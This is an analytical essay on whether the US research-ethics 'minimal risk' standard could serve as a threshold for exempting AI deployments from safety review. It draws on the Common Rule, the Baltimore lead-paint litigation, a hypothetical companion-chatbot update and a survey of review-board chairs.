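# Setting a minimal risk threshold for exempting AI deployments from safety review

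## What the everyday-risk test says and what passing it spares

Companies that build AI systems change them constantly, and so do the hospitals, banks and government offices that deploy them. They swap in a newer model, rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions, or connect an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) to another database. No developer or regulator can fully assess the safety of every change, so they need a rule for deciding which changes get a full assessment.

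One way is to sort changes by kind. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts a change of wording in a low tier, a change to how an agent retrieves memories or routes tasks in a middle tier, and a change to its access to sensitive data in a high tier. The tier determines how wide and how long the trial release must be, who must approve the change, and who may reverse it. But the paper offers these tiers only as illustrations and leaves each organisation to draw up its own, which includes deciding what makes a change low-risk.

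US rules on research with people lighten the review of studies that pose "minimal risk", meaning risks no greater than those of ordinary life. An *everyday-risk test* is any rule that lightens or waives review on this ground. The US version does less than its name suggests, so it helps to understand it before borrowing it for AI.

### The definition

The test comes from the Common Rule, the policy governing human-subjects research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. Under section 46.102(j) of the current text, published in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, a study has minimal risk if the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" that reviewers expect from it are no greater, in themselves, than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or during "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests".

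Both the probability and the magnitude of harm count, but the definition gives no rule for weighing one against the other. A reviewer has to judge how, for example, a bruised arm for half the volunteers in a study compares with a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of them. Under the University of Washington's *minimal risk* policy, reviewers consider psychological, social, economic and legal risks as well as physical ones.

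Reviewers compare the risk of the new activity with a *baseline*, which can be the risk of either daily life or routine examinations. Some procedures pass only under the second. Few people have blood drawn on an ordinary day, but a doctor may well take a little at a check-up. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* uses this as its example of minimal risk, because taking a small sample from a healthy person for research is no riskier than taking it at a routine examination. Anyone who applies the definition to AI has to decide what, if anything, replaces the examination. One candidate is an older model already in use.

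The definition leaves out benefits, which a reviewer weighs later in deciding whether to approve the study. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether "daily life" means that of healthy people or that of the particular people in the study.

### Three levels of review

By default, a full board reviews each study. A *review board*, called an institutional review board or IRB in the US, has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no tie to the institution. A majority of the members must attend the meeting, and a majority of those attending must approve the study. They must find, among other things, that the design minimizes risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the selection of subjects is fair. They should not consider the long-range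 effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. That restriction would exclude much of what people fear from AI. The board reviews the study again at least once a year.

In expedited review, the board's chair or an experienced member chosen by the chair reviews the study without a meeting. This reviewer can approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it. A new study qualifies only if its risk is minimal and its procedures appear on a list that the US Department of Health and Human Services still posts (HHS, 1998). One of the list's nine categories, for example, lets healthy adults who weigh at least 110 pounds and are not pregnant give up to 550 millilitres of blood in eight weeks, in no more than two sessions a week. Minor changes to a study that the board has already approved can also get expedited review, and the regulation sets no separate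 minimal-risk condition for them.

Most of the policy does not apply to exempt research, but section 46.104, which sets out the exemptions, never uses the phrase "minimal risk". Its eight categories mostly describe what the researchers do, such as comparing teaching methods in ordinary classrooms, running surveys, reusing existing records or holding taste tests. Some add conditions about harm. A "benign behavioral intervention", for instance, must be brief, harmless and painless, and having adults play an online game can qualify. A few require a board member to check the privacy arrangements.

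A study can have minimal risk without being exempt, and it can be exempt without having minimal risk. A small blood draw from a healthy adult fits no exempt category, so a reviewer has to look at it. A federal agency that wants to study different levels of benefit payment only has to put the project on a public list before it starts. Nobody has to make a finding about risk, although payment levels matter a good deal to the people who live on them.

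### What a finding of minimal risk changes

If a study on the expedited list is found to pose minimal risk, a single reviewer assesses it without a board meeting. The study also needs no yearly re-examination unless the board decides otherwise. The consent form does not have to explain whether injured subjects would get compensation or treatment. The board may also waive the signature on the form if the study involves no procedure that normally requires a signature outside research.

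The largest concession a minimal-risk finding can bring is a waiver of consent, but minimal risk is only one of five conditions for it in the eCFR text. The study must also be impracticable without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable data, impracticable without that data. The waiver must not damage the subjects' rights and welfare, and the investigators must inform people afterwards where appropriate. Expedited review does not itself waive consent, and HHS reminds boards that the consent rules are the same for every kind of review. In research with children, a minimal-risk finding also avoids the national panel approval that, according to CTSpedia, some studies above minimal risk need.

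The single reviewer applies the same approval criteria as the full board, but the burden of proof has shifted over time. An older text of *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allowed expedited review of listed research "if the research involves no more than minimal risk". The current text allows it "unless the reviewer determines that the study involves more than minimal risk". A reviewer who finds more than minimal risk in a listed study must record the reasons, but the regulation does not require reasons from a reviewer who accepts the listing. SACHRP's *Recommendations on the Expedited Review List*, from the department's advisory committee on research protections, also start from a presumption of minimal risk, though the reviewer must still assess each study. The 1998 list includes a warning that an activity is not minimal-risk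 simply because it is listed. The presumption and the warning are compatible as long as reviewers actually assess each study. An AI rule with the same "unless" wording would let a change through whenever a busy reviewer failed to object.

The regulation does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. In its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*, the federal Office for Human Research Protections recommends, but does not require, that institutions have someone other than the investigators decide, because of the potential conflict of interest.

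These boundaries may soon change. HHS is considering wider exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities" and more flexible review of very small changes to study plans, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage. Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew-language article *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the department had not published the full wording of the new exemptions. Blizovsky adds that the department concedes that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. If the new exemptions depend on low risk, the everyday-risk test could matter far more at the exempt level than it does now.

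### Risks too small to regulate and risks too large to accept

Two other kinds of threshold used in discussions of safety rules are easy to confuse with the everyday-risk test. A *de minimis* threshold marks a risk so small that regulators can ignore it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the closest working example, which comes from the British nuclear industry. There, a member of the public's risk of death is "broadly acceptable" below one in a million per plant per year and "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand.

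A limit of that sort is a fixed number. It stays where it is however dangerous the neighbourhood. The everyday-risk test moves with its baseline, and because ordinary life includes car journeys and ladders, an activity could exceed one in a million and still count as everyday. The consequences differ too. A risk below a de minimis threshold drops out of regulation, whereas a minimal-risk study normally stays inside it and gets a lighter review. (HHS's own phrase for the small changes it has in mind is "de minimis protocol changes", which refers to the size of the change. A small change can carry a large risk, as anyone who has misplaced a decimal point in a dose knows.)

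The thresholds proposed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are at the other end of the scale and mark the point at which a developer should stop. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies undertook to define when severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) include severe harm to public safety and human rights among these risks, from help with biological weapons to large-scale discrimination. Developers can still weaken these limits. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares developers' safety frameworks over time, describes how a pledge not to release a high-risk model externally later became permission to deploy it once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate.

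A model whose risk is below the intolerable level does not automatically qualify for an exemption. A wide range of systems fall between the everyday and intolerable levels, and these need review, though they may well pass it. A developer learns whether a model is near an intolerable threshold by testing it, which is a large part of review. An everyday-risk test, by contrast, has to be applied before review, with less evidence, or it saves no work.

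Of the AI thresholds now in use, the one based on computing power comes closest to deciding who skips review. Koessler and colleagues recommend it as a first filter because training computation is easy to measure, though they call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. They consider direct estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, which should worry anyone who wants to compare an AI system's risk with that of daily life. A computing threshold can also cover systems that such a comparison would exempt. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) would have developers of such models file at least a brief report even when a model used in-house poses no higher risk than systems already open to the public.

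### What an AI developer might skip

An AI exemption could cover a whole system, such as a spam filter, or only one use of a system, since the same model might summarise meeting notes in one office and advise on medication in another. It could also cover a new model that resembles an old one, or a change to something already in service, which is the most common case. Developers already have rules for when a change calls for another review. One framework in *Silent Revision* aims for quarterly evaluations, and holds them sooner if a system's performance has grown sixfold. For models that developers use internally, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a new report whenever the model's means, motive or opportunity to cause harm has increased.

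An exemption also spares different parties different requirements, because *full safety review*, the complete assessment a system or change would otherwise face, has no standard contents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives its top grade only to places that combine red teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its faults), evaluation of the whole system and not only the model, and assessment before deployment. It counts licensing or filing requirements separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) goes further for critical uses such as clinical care, calling for formal safety analysis, independent red teaming and, where the law provides for it, a regulator's approval in advance. For moderate-risk agents, it calls for standardised tests and automated monitoring. Low-risk agents may need only a light self-assessment by the people who built or deployed them.

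An everyday-risk test for AI therefore has to specify who decides whether a deployment passes, as well as what the baseline is. The Common Rule bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A company that classifies its own product has such an interest, because an exemption saves it time and money. Such *self-classification* is common outside research ethics.

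The rule also has to specify what evidence an applicant must submit, and when. A review board receives a written study plan before the first volunteer arrives. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* aims for something similar by having developers assign the tier and its requirements before they test a change, so that nobody can reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards.

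A mistaken exemption may also go unnoticed. Institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems in board-reviewed studies to the board and the government, and the board can suspend or end a study. Exempt research mostly falls outside those duties, so a study exempted by mistake can continue without anyone being obliged to notice. The same problem could arise in AI. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* would give developers 14 days to replace a safety case, the argument that a system is acceptably safe, once events have significantly invalidated it, but a developer exempted from writing a safety case would have none to replace.

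## Whose everyday life counts in US research rules, and the Baltimore lead-paint study

The Common Rule doesn't specify whose daily life sets the baseline, so a review board has to choose. Its choice can determine whether a study counts as minimal risk, because a child in a war zone faces far more danger in an ordinary week than a child in a quiet suburb. Under the *general-population standard*, the baseline is the daily life of average or healthy people in safe surroundings. Under the *relative standard*, it is the daily life of the particular people exposed, however dangerous that life is.

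### Where the ambiguity came from

The first US definition of minimal risk came from a national commission that Congress created after the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed. In its 1977 report on research with children, the commission tied minimal risk to the harm normally met in the daily lives or routine examinations "of healthy children", according to the National Academies' *Defining, Interpreting, and Applying Concepts of Risk and Benefit in Clinical Research* (2004).

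In 1981 HHS turned the idea into a regulation. In the preamble, which explains the rule but is not part of it, the department referred instead to the daily lives "of the subjects of the research". It made this change in response to public comments, according to the National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014). The regulation contained neither phrase, so a board could cite the commission for one standard or the preamble for the other without contradicting the binding text.

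The separate rules for research on prisoners do refer to "healthy persons". Without those words, a review board could have used the violence of prison life as its baseline for minimal risk.

A committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, rejected the relative standard for children in 2004. Its main objection was that the standard unjustly lets researchers expose children to more risk because illness, poverty or a violent home already does. (Oddly, the standard would also require researchers to be unusually careful with children whose lives are unusually safe.) The committee added that the standard strains the ordinary meaning of "minimal" and could cause social conflict if poor families learned that researchers could expose their children to more risk than children from better-off families. It recommended a baseline of "average, healthy, normal children",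 adjusted for age. It also said reviewers should consider how long a harm lasts and how often researchers repeat a procedure, since several harmless procedures may together cause harm.

The federal advisory committee SACHRP followed in 2008 with worked examples. Its *Understanding Minimal Risk* fixes the threshold at the daily risks of "the average person", and only the risk of the study varies with who takes part. In one example, leukaemia patients would undergo three bone-marrow biopsies in five days for research. They have all had biopsies as part of their treatment, so the procedure is, in a sense, part of their daily life. SACHRP still puts the study above minimal risk, because experience doesn't make a biopsy less painful or less likely to cause bleeding or infection.

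Participants' familiarity with a procedure counts only when it reduces the harm. A three-hour interview about psychiatric symptoms and personal relationships could upset someone who had never had one. Outpatients with schizophrenia are used to such interviews and will probably find this one less intrusive, so SACHRP judges the study to be minimal-risk for them.

The same method can also put a study above the minimal risk threshold. Memory tests are harmless to healthy volunteers, but cocaine users who take them could face prosecution or lose their jobs if their drug use became known. SACHRP treats the legal risk that cocaine users already live with as irrelevant, though strong confidentiality measures could bring the study below the threshold. In another example, South Asian villagers who have lived through a tsunami and years of civil unrest might suffer for criticising local leaders in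 a focus group. SACHRP notes that if the villagers' own lives set the threshold, even studies that would exceed minimal risk elsewhere would count as minimal risk there.

SACHRP also considers a study in which young athletes and people aged 65 to 80 with risk factors for heart disease all exercise to their limit. The test might be minimal-risk for the athletes alone, but it isn't for the older group, so the whole study is above minimal risk.

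A consensus conference reported in *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* urged federal regulators to adopt SACHRP's recommendations as guidance. In 2014 the National Research Council described a consensus against the relative standard, which its own 2003 report had failed to reach. But it found the phrase "healthy persons" inadequate, because a healthy person may live on a street where shootings are common. It recommended adding "the general population" to the definition and issuing guidance that this means "healthy persons living in safe environments". South Africa's Medical Research Council had already addressed the problem by referring to the daily lives of "people in a stable society", as Wendler's *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (2006) notes.

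The 2018 revision of the Common Rule adopted none of this wording. It moved the definition from paragraph (i) of section 46.102 to paragraph (j) but left it unchanged. Boards that use the relative standard go against a good deal of expert advice, but they don't violate the text of the rule.

### Whether common risks are acceptable ones

Deciding whose daily life sets the baseline doesn't settle the harder question of why the risks of anyone's daily life should justify imposing similar risks in research. People put up with many dangers that they would remove if they could. Binik and Weijer's *Why the Debate over Minimal Risk Needs to be Reconsidered* (2014) argues that treating the dispute as a choice between a uniform and a relative standard has held up progress.

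The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, whose work the Institute of Medicine drew on, objected that the relative standard defeats the purpose of the threshold, which is to identify risks low enough to impose on children who will gain nothing from a study. In 2005, Robert Nelson and Lainie Friedman Ross also defended a single standard of research risk for all children. A single standard treats rich and poor children alike, but it doesn't show that the average child's risks are acceptable.

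The Institute of Medicine's committee saw this difficulty. An earlier federal advisory body had proposed a baseline of "socially allowable" risks that parents generally let their children run. The committee replied that, in a state where the law allowed schools to spank pupils and most people approved, a researcher could claim that hitting a child was minimal-risk. Yet the committee's own phrase, "average, healthy, normal children", doesn't clearly exclude spanking, since an average child in that state might well be spanked at school. The National Research Council's word "safe" excludes it more clearly, but calling a child's surroundings safe requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and the baseline was supposed to supply that judgement.

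The best defence of the relative standard draws on a 1993 argument by Benjamin Freedman, Abraham Fuks and Charles Weijer that research risks at the level of daily life largely replace other risks. A child who spends an hour at a clinic isn't spending that hour on a climbing frame, so the child's total risk stays about the same. Followed strictly, this argument leads to the relative standard, because the risks a child gives up depend on that child's own life, and a child from a dangerous neighbourhood gives up more of them.

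Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, replies that some research risks continue after the visit ends. A child who takes an experimental drug and then goes cycling faces the risks of both. Freedman and his colleagues had claimed only that research risks substitute for everyday ones "to a degree", and Binik accepts their argument for procedures whose risks end when the procedure does.

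Snyder, Miller and Gray defended the relative standard in 2011, using HIV vaccine trials with South African adolescents as their example. They argued that the ethical objections to it were weaker than most commentators believed. The standard has some appeal, since a threshold set by life in safer places might keep adolescents out of research on a disease that particularly threatens them. But a fixed threshold need not exclude such groups. Lanphear, Paulson and Beirne (2006), in *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards*, accept studies that mainly enrol disadvantaged children if the hazard mainly affects them and the findings can help them. They still want the average healthy child as the baseline and, borrowing a phrase from an earlier writer, call the alternative "a kind of societally induced double jeopardy".

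Resnik (2005), in *Eliminating the daily life risks standard from the definition of minimal risk*, would drop daily life and compare research only with routine examinations. This would make the test much easier to apply, because a child's check-up has a fairly short list of parts, such as measuring height and weight, testing sight and hearing, and perhaps taking blood, while daily life includes almost anything. Kopelman had complained that the daily-life comparison explains "the obscure" with "the more obscure", and Binik counts her among those who favour routine examinations.

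A sick child's routine examinations can be painful and risky, so the Institute of Medicine's committee had to specify healthy children for this half of the definition too. Binik also objects that a parent accepts the needle at a check-up because the results may help the child, and that this reason doesn't apply to a study that offers the child no benefit.

How much this objection matters depends on what the threshold is used for. If it only determines which studies need full board review, the size of the risk matters but its original purpose doesn't, and a list of familiar procedures will serve. If it also limits how much risk researchers may impose on people who can't consent, as it does for children, then the reason people accept the everyday risks used for comparison matters a great deal. Anyone borrowing the test for AI would need to decide which use they intend, because many of the people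 a deployment affects won't have agreed to it.

Wendler has proposed comparing the risks of research with those that society lets children take in charitable activities. This meets Binik's objection because charity work, like research, exposes a child to some risk for other people's sake. Binik finds the standard too narrow because it would offer no basis for research on babies. Infants do no charity work, and Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses, excludes children under five from all its activities.

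Binik's own baseline is the daily life of children who are not unduly burdened, meaning children who fare well. Such children have a high degree of certain goods, including health, play, close relationships and bodily integrity. This deals with the spanking case, because a child whom adults hit is, on this view, missing one of these goods. However, a review board would need a theory of what makes a childhood go well. Binik criticises another proposal, based on the risks parents take in bringing up their children, because good parents disagree about what is good for a child. John Stuart Mill's father, for example, started him on Greek at three, and by twenty Mill was severely depressed. People could disagree about Binik's list of goods in much the same way.

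In a 2017 article, Binik tries to explain why the risks in even a good childhood carry moral weight, which Wendler had denied. Psychologists have found that people judge everyday dangers badly, so accepting a danger may show only that they haven't thought about it. Binik answers that parents deciding whether to take a child to the shops consider whether the trip is worthwhile. They don't look up accident rates, and most would still go if they learned that they had underestimated them. On this account, people accept daily risks as a reasonable trade between safety and the kind of life they want to live together.

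One objection is that children benefit from daily activities, such as having fun on a dangerous playground, whereas a study may offer its subjects nothing. Binik replies that many daily activities don't benefit the child, such as sitting in the car during a parent's errand, and that others serve the community. For example, sorting the recycling exposes a child to cuts in order to benefit future generations.

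I find the shopping example less decisive than Binik does.

A family that keeps driving after learning the accident rate may be acting on its values, or it may have no public transport to use instead. The argument also justifies a risk by the activity's purpose, so a new activity with an equal risk needs a similarly worthwhile purpose. Binik thinks research with children has one.

### The lead-paint study

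A study of lead paint in Baltimore is a well-known test case in the dispute over baselines. In the early 1990s lead paint was poisoning children in the city's older houses. Removing all of it often cost more than the house was worth, so some landlords abandoned their properties. The Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's research and treatment centre associated with Johns Hopkins University, studied whether cheaper repairs would protect children well enough. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave it a $200,000 contract for the work in 1993.

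Judge Cathell (2001), in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc*, describes a study of five groups of 25 houses. The researchers randomly assigned houses with lead paint to one of three levels of repair and used the other two groups for comparison.

| Group | Houses | Work done | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contained lead paint | Scraping loose paint, repainting, special vacuuming and wet cleaning | $1,650 |
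| 2 | Contained lead paint | As group 1, plus smoother floors and treatment of windows and doors to reduce friction | $3,500 |
| 3 | Contained lead paint | As group 2, plus new windows, covered exterior door trim and some floor coverings | $6,000–7,000 |
| 4 | Previously had all lead paint treated | None during the study | – |
| 5 | Built after 1980, presumed free of lead paint | None | – |

The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (2005) points out that no group lived in a house with untreated lead hazards. The researchers planned to measure lead in each house's dust and in the resident children's blood over two years. They needed families with a child between five months and four years old, and turned away those with immediate plans to move. They helped landlords get public grants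 or loans for the repairs and encouraged them to rent to families with young children.

The consent form stated that the repairs were not expected to remove all exposure to lead. According to Cathell, it did not clearly state that the researchers thought lead might build up in the children's blood, or that they would use the blood results to judge the repairs. Parents received $5 at first and $15 for each later questionnaire.

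Two mothers sued. Ericka Grimes had lived in her house since birth when her mother joined the study in March 1993. Dust samples taken that month showed "hot spots", but the institute did not report them to her mother until December. The lead in Ericka's blood rose from less than 9 micrograms per decilitre in April to 32 in September, when the level of concern was 10.

In May 1994, Myron Higgins moved into a house his mother had found through a newspaper advertisement. The landlord had already given it the second level of repairs for the study. Myron's blood lead was 17.5 in June, 21 in July and 11 in November. The institute's first letter about the dust left out high readings from one sampling method and reported lower readings from another, which suggested that the house was as clean as a fully renovated one. The two children's results show what was at stake for the families, though they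 can't show whether the repairs worked in general.

### The argument that the children would have lived there anyway

*The Lead-Based Paint Abatement Repair & Maintenance Study in Baltimore* (Pollak, 2002) argues that the study did not increase any child's risk and could be expected to reduce it. Pollak was general counsel of Johns Hopkins Medicine and so had an interest in defending the study, but Baltimore's children did already face a high risk. About 95% of the city's housing dated from before the 1978 ban on lead house paint. In the worst neighbourhoods, up to 60% of the children tested had blood lead above 10 micrograms per deciliter, 20 to 30 times the national rate. No law then required landlords to carry out preventive repairs. Pollak argues that without the study, poor children would have gone on living in unrepaired old houses.

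A reviewer could use this argument in two ways. One is to raise the threshold, arguing that lead is part of daily life in East Baltimore, so a study that exposes local children to a similar amount is minimal-risk. A fixed threshold like SACHRP's rules out this relative standard. The other is to keep the threshold but attribute less risk to the study, arguing that the lead was already there and the research added only some blood tests and questionnaires. A fixed threshold doesn't rule that out. *In Defense of the Hopkins Lead Abatement Studies* (2002), which Ross published before helping to defend a single standard for all children, is therefore consistent with that standard.

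The second version depends on what would have happened without the study. Ericka already lived in the house, and without the study nobody would have tested the dust, so the nine months of silence seem to have left her no worse off. Myron's case is less clear, because his mother might have rented the same house unrepaired, or another with more or less lead. She also contended that the reassuring letter misled her, and a mother who wrongly believes her house is clean may take fewer precautions than one who has heard nothing.

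There is also a moral objection that doesn't depend on these facts. If the comparison is always with what poor families would otherwise have had, researchers can offer them a treatment they know to be inferior and still count it as an improvement. Critics of the study accused it of applying a double standard and exploiting its participants. *Justice and fairness in the Kennedy Krieger institute lead paint study* (Buchanan and Miller, 2006) responds to these charges by defending research on cheaper, less effective measures. Such research is useful when nobody will pay for the better treatment, because a repair that landlords can afford may protect more children than one they can't. But those benefits don't make the risk minimal, so they should be weighed in a full review.

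Review boards have accepted similar reasoning. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* describes a 2004 federal study of children in homes with high pesticide use, which three boards classified as minimal-risk. The researchers planned 30 visits over two years to take samples and offered families $970 and a video camera. Parents didn't have to use pesticides to take part, and the researchers planned to warn them of dangerous levels. The classification makes sense if the boards left the families' existing exposure out of the study's risk or treated it as the baseline. The study still caused a public controversy.

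For the lead study, the Hopkins review board turned to a different federal rule, which allows riskier research on children if it might benefit them directly. In a May 1992 letter, the board suggested saying that the children in modern houses, who served only as a comparison group, would benefit by learning whether safe housing alone kept their lead levels acceptable. Cathell wrote that the board had encouraged the researchers to misrepresent the study's purpose to bring it under a lower standard. Fixing the baseline would not have prevented this, because the board was helping the researchers avoid the comparison with everyday risks altogether.

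### What the Maryland court decided

The trial courts had dismissed both suits, ruling that the researchers owed the children no legal duty. In August 2001 Maryland's highest court reversed them and sent the cases back for trial. It held that such research normally creates a special relationship between researcher and subject, from which duties can arise. The court thereby answered the argument that silence left Ericka no worse off, since researchers who know of a danger to their subjects may owe them more than leaving things as they were.

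The court went further and declared that parents could not consent to a child taking part in research that offered no therapeutic benefit and carried "any risk" to the child's health. Taken literally, this would have prohibited even a blood test on a healthy child. Johns Hopkins and two associations of universities and medical colleges asked the court to reconsider.

In its October 2001 order in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc*, the Court of Appeals of Maryland refused to reconsider its decision, but explained that by "any risk" it had meant any risk beyond "the minimal kind of risk that is inherent in any endeavor". It added that its only legal conclusion was that the trial courts should not have dismissed the suits. It left open whether the study offered the children a benefit and whether its risk was more than minimal. Judge Raker dissented, arguing that nobody had raised these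 policy questions in the case and that the legislature should settle them.

Pollak reads the clarification as adopting the federal definition in substance. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine are less sure, because the court didn't mention the federal regulations. They also note that the clarification seems to forbid some research that those regulations permit, such as studies of a child's disorder whose risks are slightly more than minimal. Unlike the federal definition, the court's wording refers to risk "inherent in any endeavor". Nobody can avoid a risk of that kind, and lead dust in a rented Baltimore house hardly qualifies. The phrase leaves little room for a baseline drawn from one neighbourhood, though the court never ruled on the relative standard itself.

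### A companion chatbot for isolated teenagers

A companion chatbot is an AI system that plays the part of a friend or partner. Suppose a developer wants to release an update to one without full safety review. The update lets the chatbot remember months of conversation and start conversations itself. Many of the heaviest users are teenagers with few friends, and the harm in question is an episode of distress serious enough to need professional help.

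Suppose, using invented numbers, that the update would cause 4 such episodes a month for every 1,000 isolated teenagers who use it. The table compares this rate with the rates for different groups in an ordinary month without the update.

| Baseline | Everyday episodes per 1,000 | Does the update pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated teenagers themselves (relative standard) | 20 | Yes |
| Average teenagers (SACHRP) | 6 | Yes |
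| Healthy teenagers in safe surroundings (National Research Council) | 3 | No |
| Teenagers who fare well (Binik) | 1 | No |
| A mood questionnaire at a routine check-up (Resnik) | Close to 0 | No |

The two versions of the general-population standard give different results here because average teenagers include some who are ill or live with violence. Binik's baseline is lower than the National Research Council's because a healthy teenager in a safe suburb can still have no friends, and close relationships are on Binik's list of goods. A milder update that caused 2 episodes would pass the Council's test but fail Binik's. Resnik's standard was designed for research procedures, and it's debatable whether any part of a check-up resembles months of conversation with an AI.

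The relative standard would allow an update that caused 20 episodes per 1,000, even though this would double the rate of serious distress among isolated teenagers. The developer might argue, as Freedman and his colleagues did for research, that time with the chatbot replaces time these teenagers would have spent alone or on other websites, but distress can continue after the conversation ends, like the effects of the drug in Binik's cycling example.

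The developer might also borrow Pollak's argument and say that these teenagers would have been lonely anyway. The analogy with Baltimore is weaker than it looks, because the researchers there hadn't painted the houses, whereas a chatbot that takes up a teenager's evenings could add to the isolation that sets the baseline. Harm from one version would then make the test easier for the next. The same problem would arise more slowly under the general-population standard, because if most teenagers come to use such chatbots, the harm the chatbots do becomes part of average daily life. Comparing a new AI model with those already on the market carries a similar danger.

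The update might cause almost no distress among teenagers with plenty of friends. But by SACHRP's reasoning about the athletes and the older volunteers, a deployment that includes both these teenagers and isolated ones fails the minimal risk test if it fails for either group. The developer could try to exclude isolated teenagers and seek an exemption for everyone else, much as researchers screen out children with haemophilia from a study that involves injections. It would then have to find out which users are isolated, which raises privacy risks.

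Binik's defence of daily risks raises a different problem for the developer. Teenagers who make friends risk rejection and heartbreak, and most parents accept this because friendship is worth having. A chatbot that caused harm at the same rate would need comparable value to justify that harm. Establishing whether it has that value for a lonely fifteen-year-old would require much of the evidence a full safety review collects, so the developer could hardly do this in an application to skip the review.

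## How 188 review-board chairs applied the same definition

Choosing a baseline would settle whether the chatbot update passes only if different reviewers reached the same answer from the same rule and facts. Shah, Whittle and colleagues tested this in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004) on people who make minimal-risk decisions as part of their job. Between May and August 2002, they telephoned chairs of US review boards and asked them to rate the risk of common research procedures.

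The researchers began with 262 boards. They took 154 from lists of children's hospitals and university paediatrics departments and 37 from an industry association's list of independent boards, and drew the other 71 at random from a federal list of 1,113. They left out boards that had closed, boards that reviewed few studies or none with children, and chairs with less than a year's experience. That left 224 chairs, of whom 188 (84%) took part. The sample leaned towards boards that specialise in children, so it probably showed more agreement than a purely random one would have. Four-fifths of the chairs had served on a board for at least six years, and 91% called themselves moderately or very familiar with the federal rules on research with children.

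The chairs had to imagine each procedure being done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research and then choose one of three categories. The category determines whether a board can legally approve a study that offers children no direct benefit. At minimal risk, the board can approve it with one parent's permission. At a "minor increase over minimal risk", the study must also be likely to yield knowledge about the children's own disorder or condition. Above that, the board can't approve it.

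| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw (10 ml) | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Weekly blood draw for six months | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
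| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because chairs could answer "don't know".)

The single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority called minimal-risk. Two chairs picked at random from those who gave an answer would agree about the blood draw 70% of the time, but about the allergy test only 36% of the time, barely more often than if each had chosen a category at random. Chairs would be least consistent in applying a rule based only on whether a risk is minimal to the MRI scan, which 90 thought was minimal-risk and 83 thought wasn't.

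Shah and colleagues argue that some of the chairs' answers contradict the regulation. The definition mentions routine examinations and tests, yet 70% of chairs rated allergy skin testing, which the researchers call routine, as above minimal risk. This is less clearly a mistake than they suggest. Skin testing is routine for a child with a suspected allergy but isn't usually part of a healthy 11-year-old's check-up, so the answer depends on which children's routine tests the definition refers to.

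The researchers also asked about lumbar punctures, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord with a needle, in ill children who had already had many. For these children, 6% of chairs called the procedure minimal-risk, compared with 2% for healthy children. The researchers think some chairs may have been using the relative standard. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to 11 chairs against 4, and a chair might instead have thought that experienced patients would be less frightened. The share who considered the procedure too risky for a board to approve changed more, from 78% for healthy children to 56% for the ill children. The federal rules give some reason for that change, because they allow a minor increase over minimal risk only if the experience is similar to what the children already go through.

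Federal guidance states that payment to participants doesn't count as a benefit of research. But 10% of chairs made the plainer error of counting it as a direct benefit to the child, which could help to justify a riskier study.

### Missing data, vague words and different values

Shah and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. One is a lack of data, especially about harms that aren't physical. Nobody had measured how anxious an allergy test makes a child, so chairs had to guess. The other is vague wording. The regulation defines "minimal" by a comparison but gives no standard for a "minor increase".

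The drug study helps to separate these causes, because the researchers told the chairs the drug's exact risk of death and said it had no other adverse effects. Chairs who still disagreed may have lacked facts about the risks of daily life. Few people know that, by the researchers' estimate, a child runs about the same risk of death on one rush-hour car trip across town.

Even if two chairs knew both figures, they could disagree because they have different values. Chairs must decide for themselves how to weigh probability against severity, and one may find any avoidable risk of a child's death unacceptable in research. Values probably also affected the ratings of the sex survey, which 44% of chairs thought minimal-risk and 19% thought too risky to approve. The survey of chairs didn't test this explanation directly, but the differences by age fit it. Chairs aged 60 or over tended to rate several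 procedures as less risky than chairs under 50 did, while a chair's profession and years of board experience made no significant difference. The age estimates are very imprecise, though.

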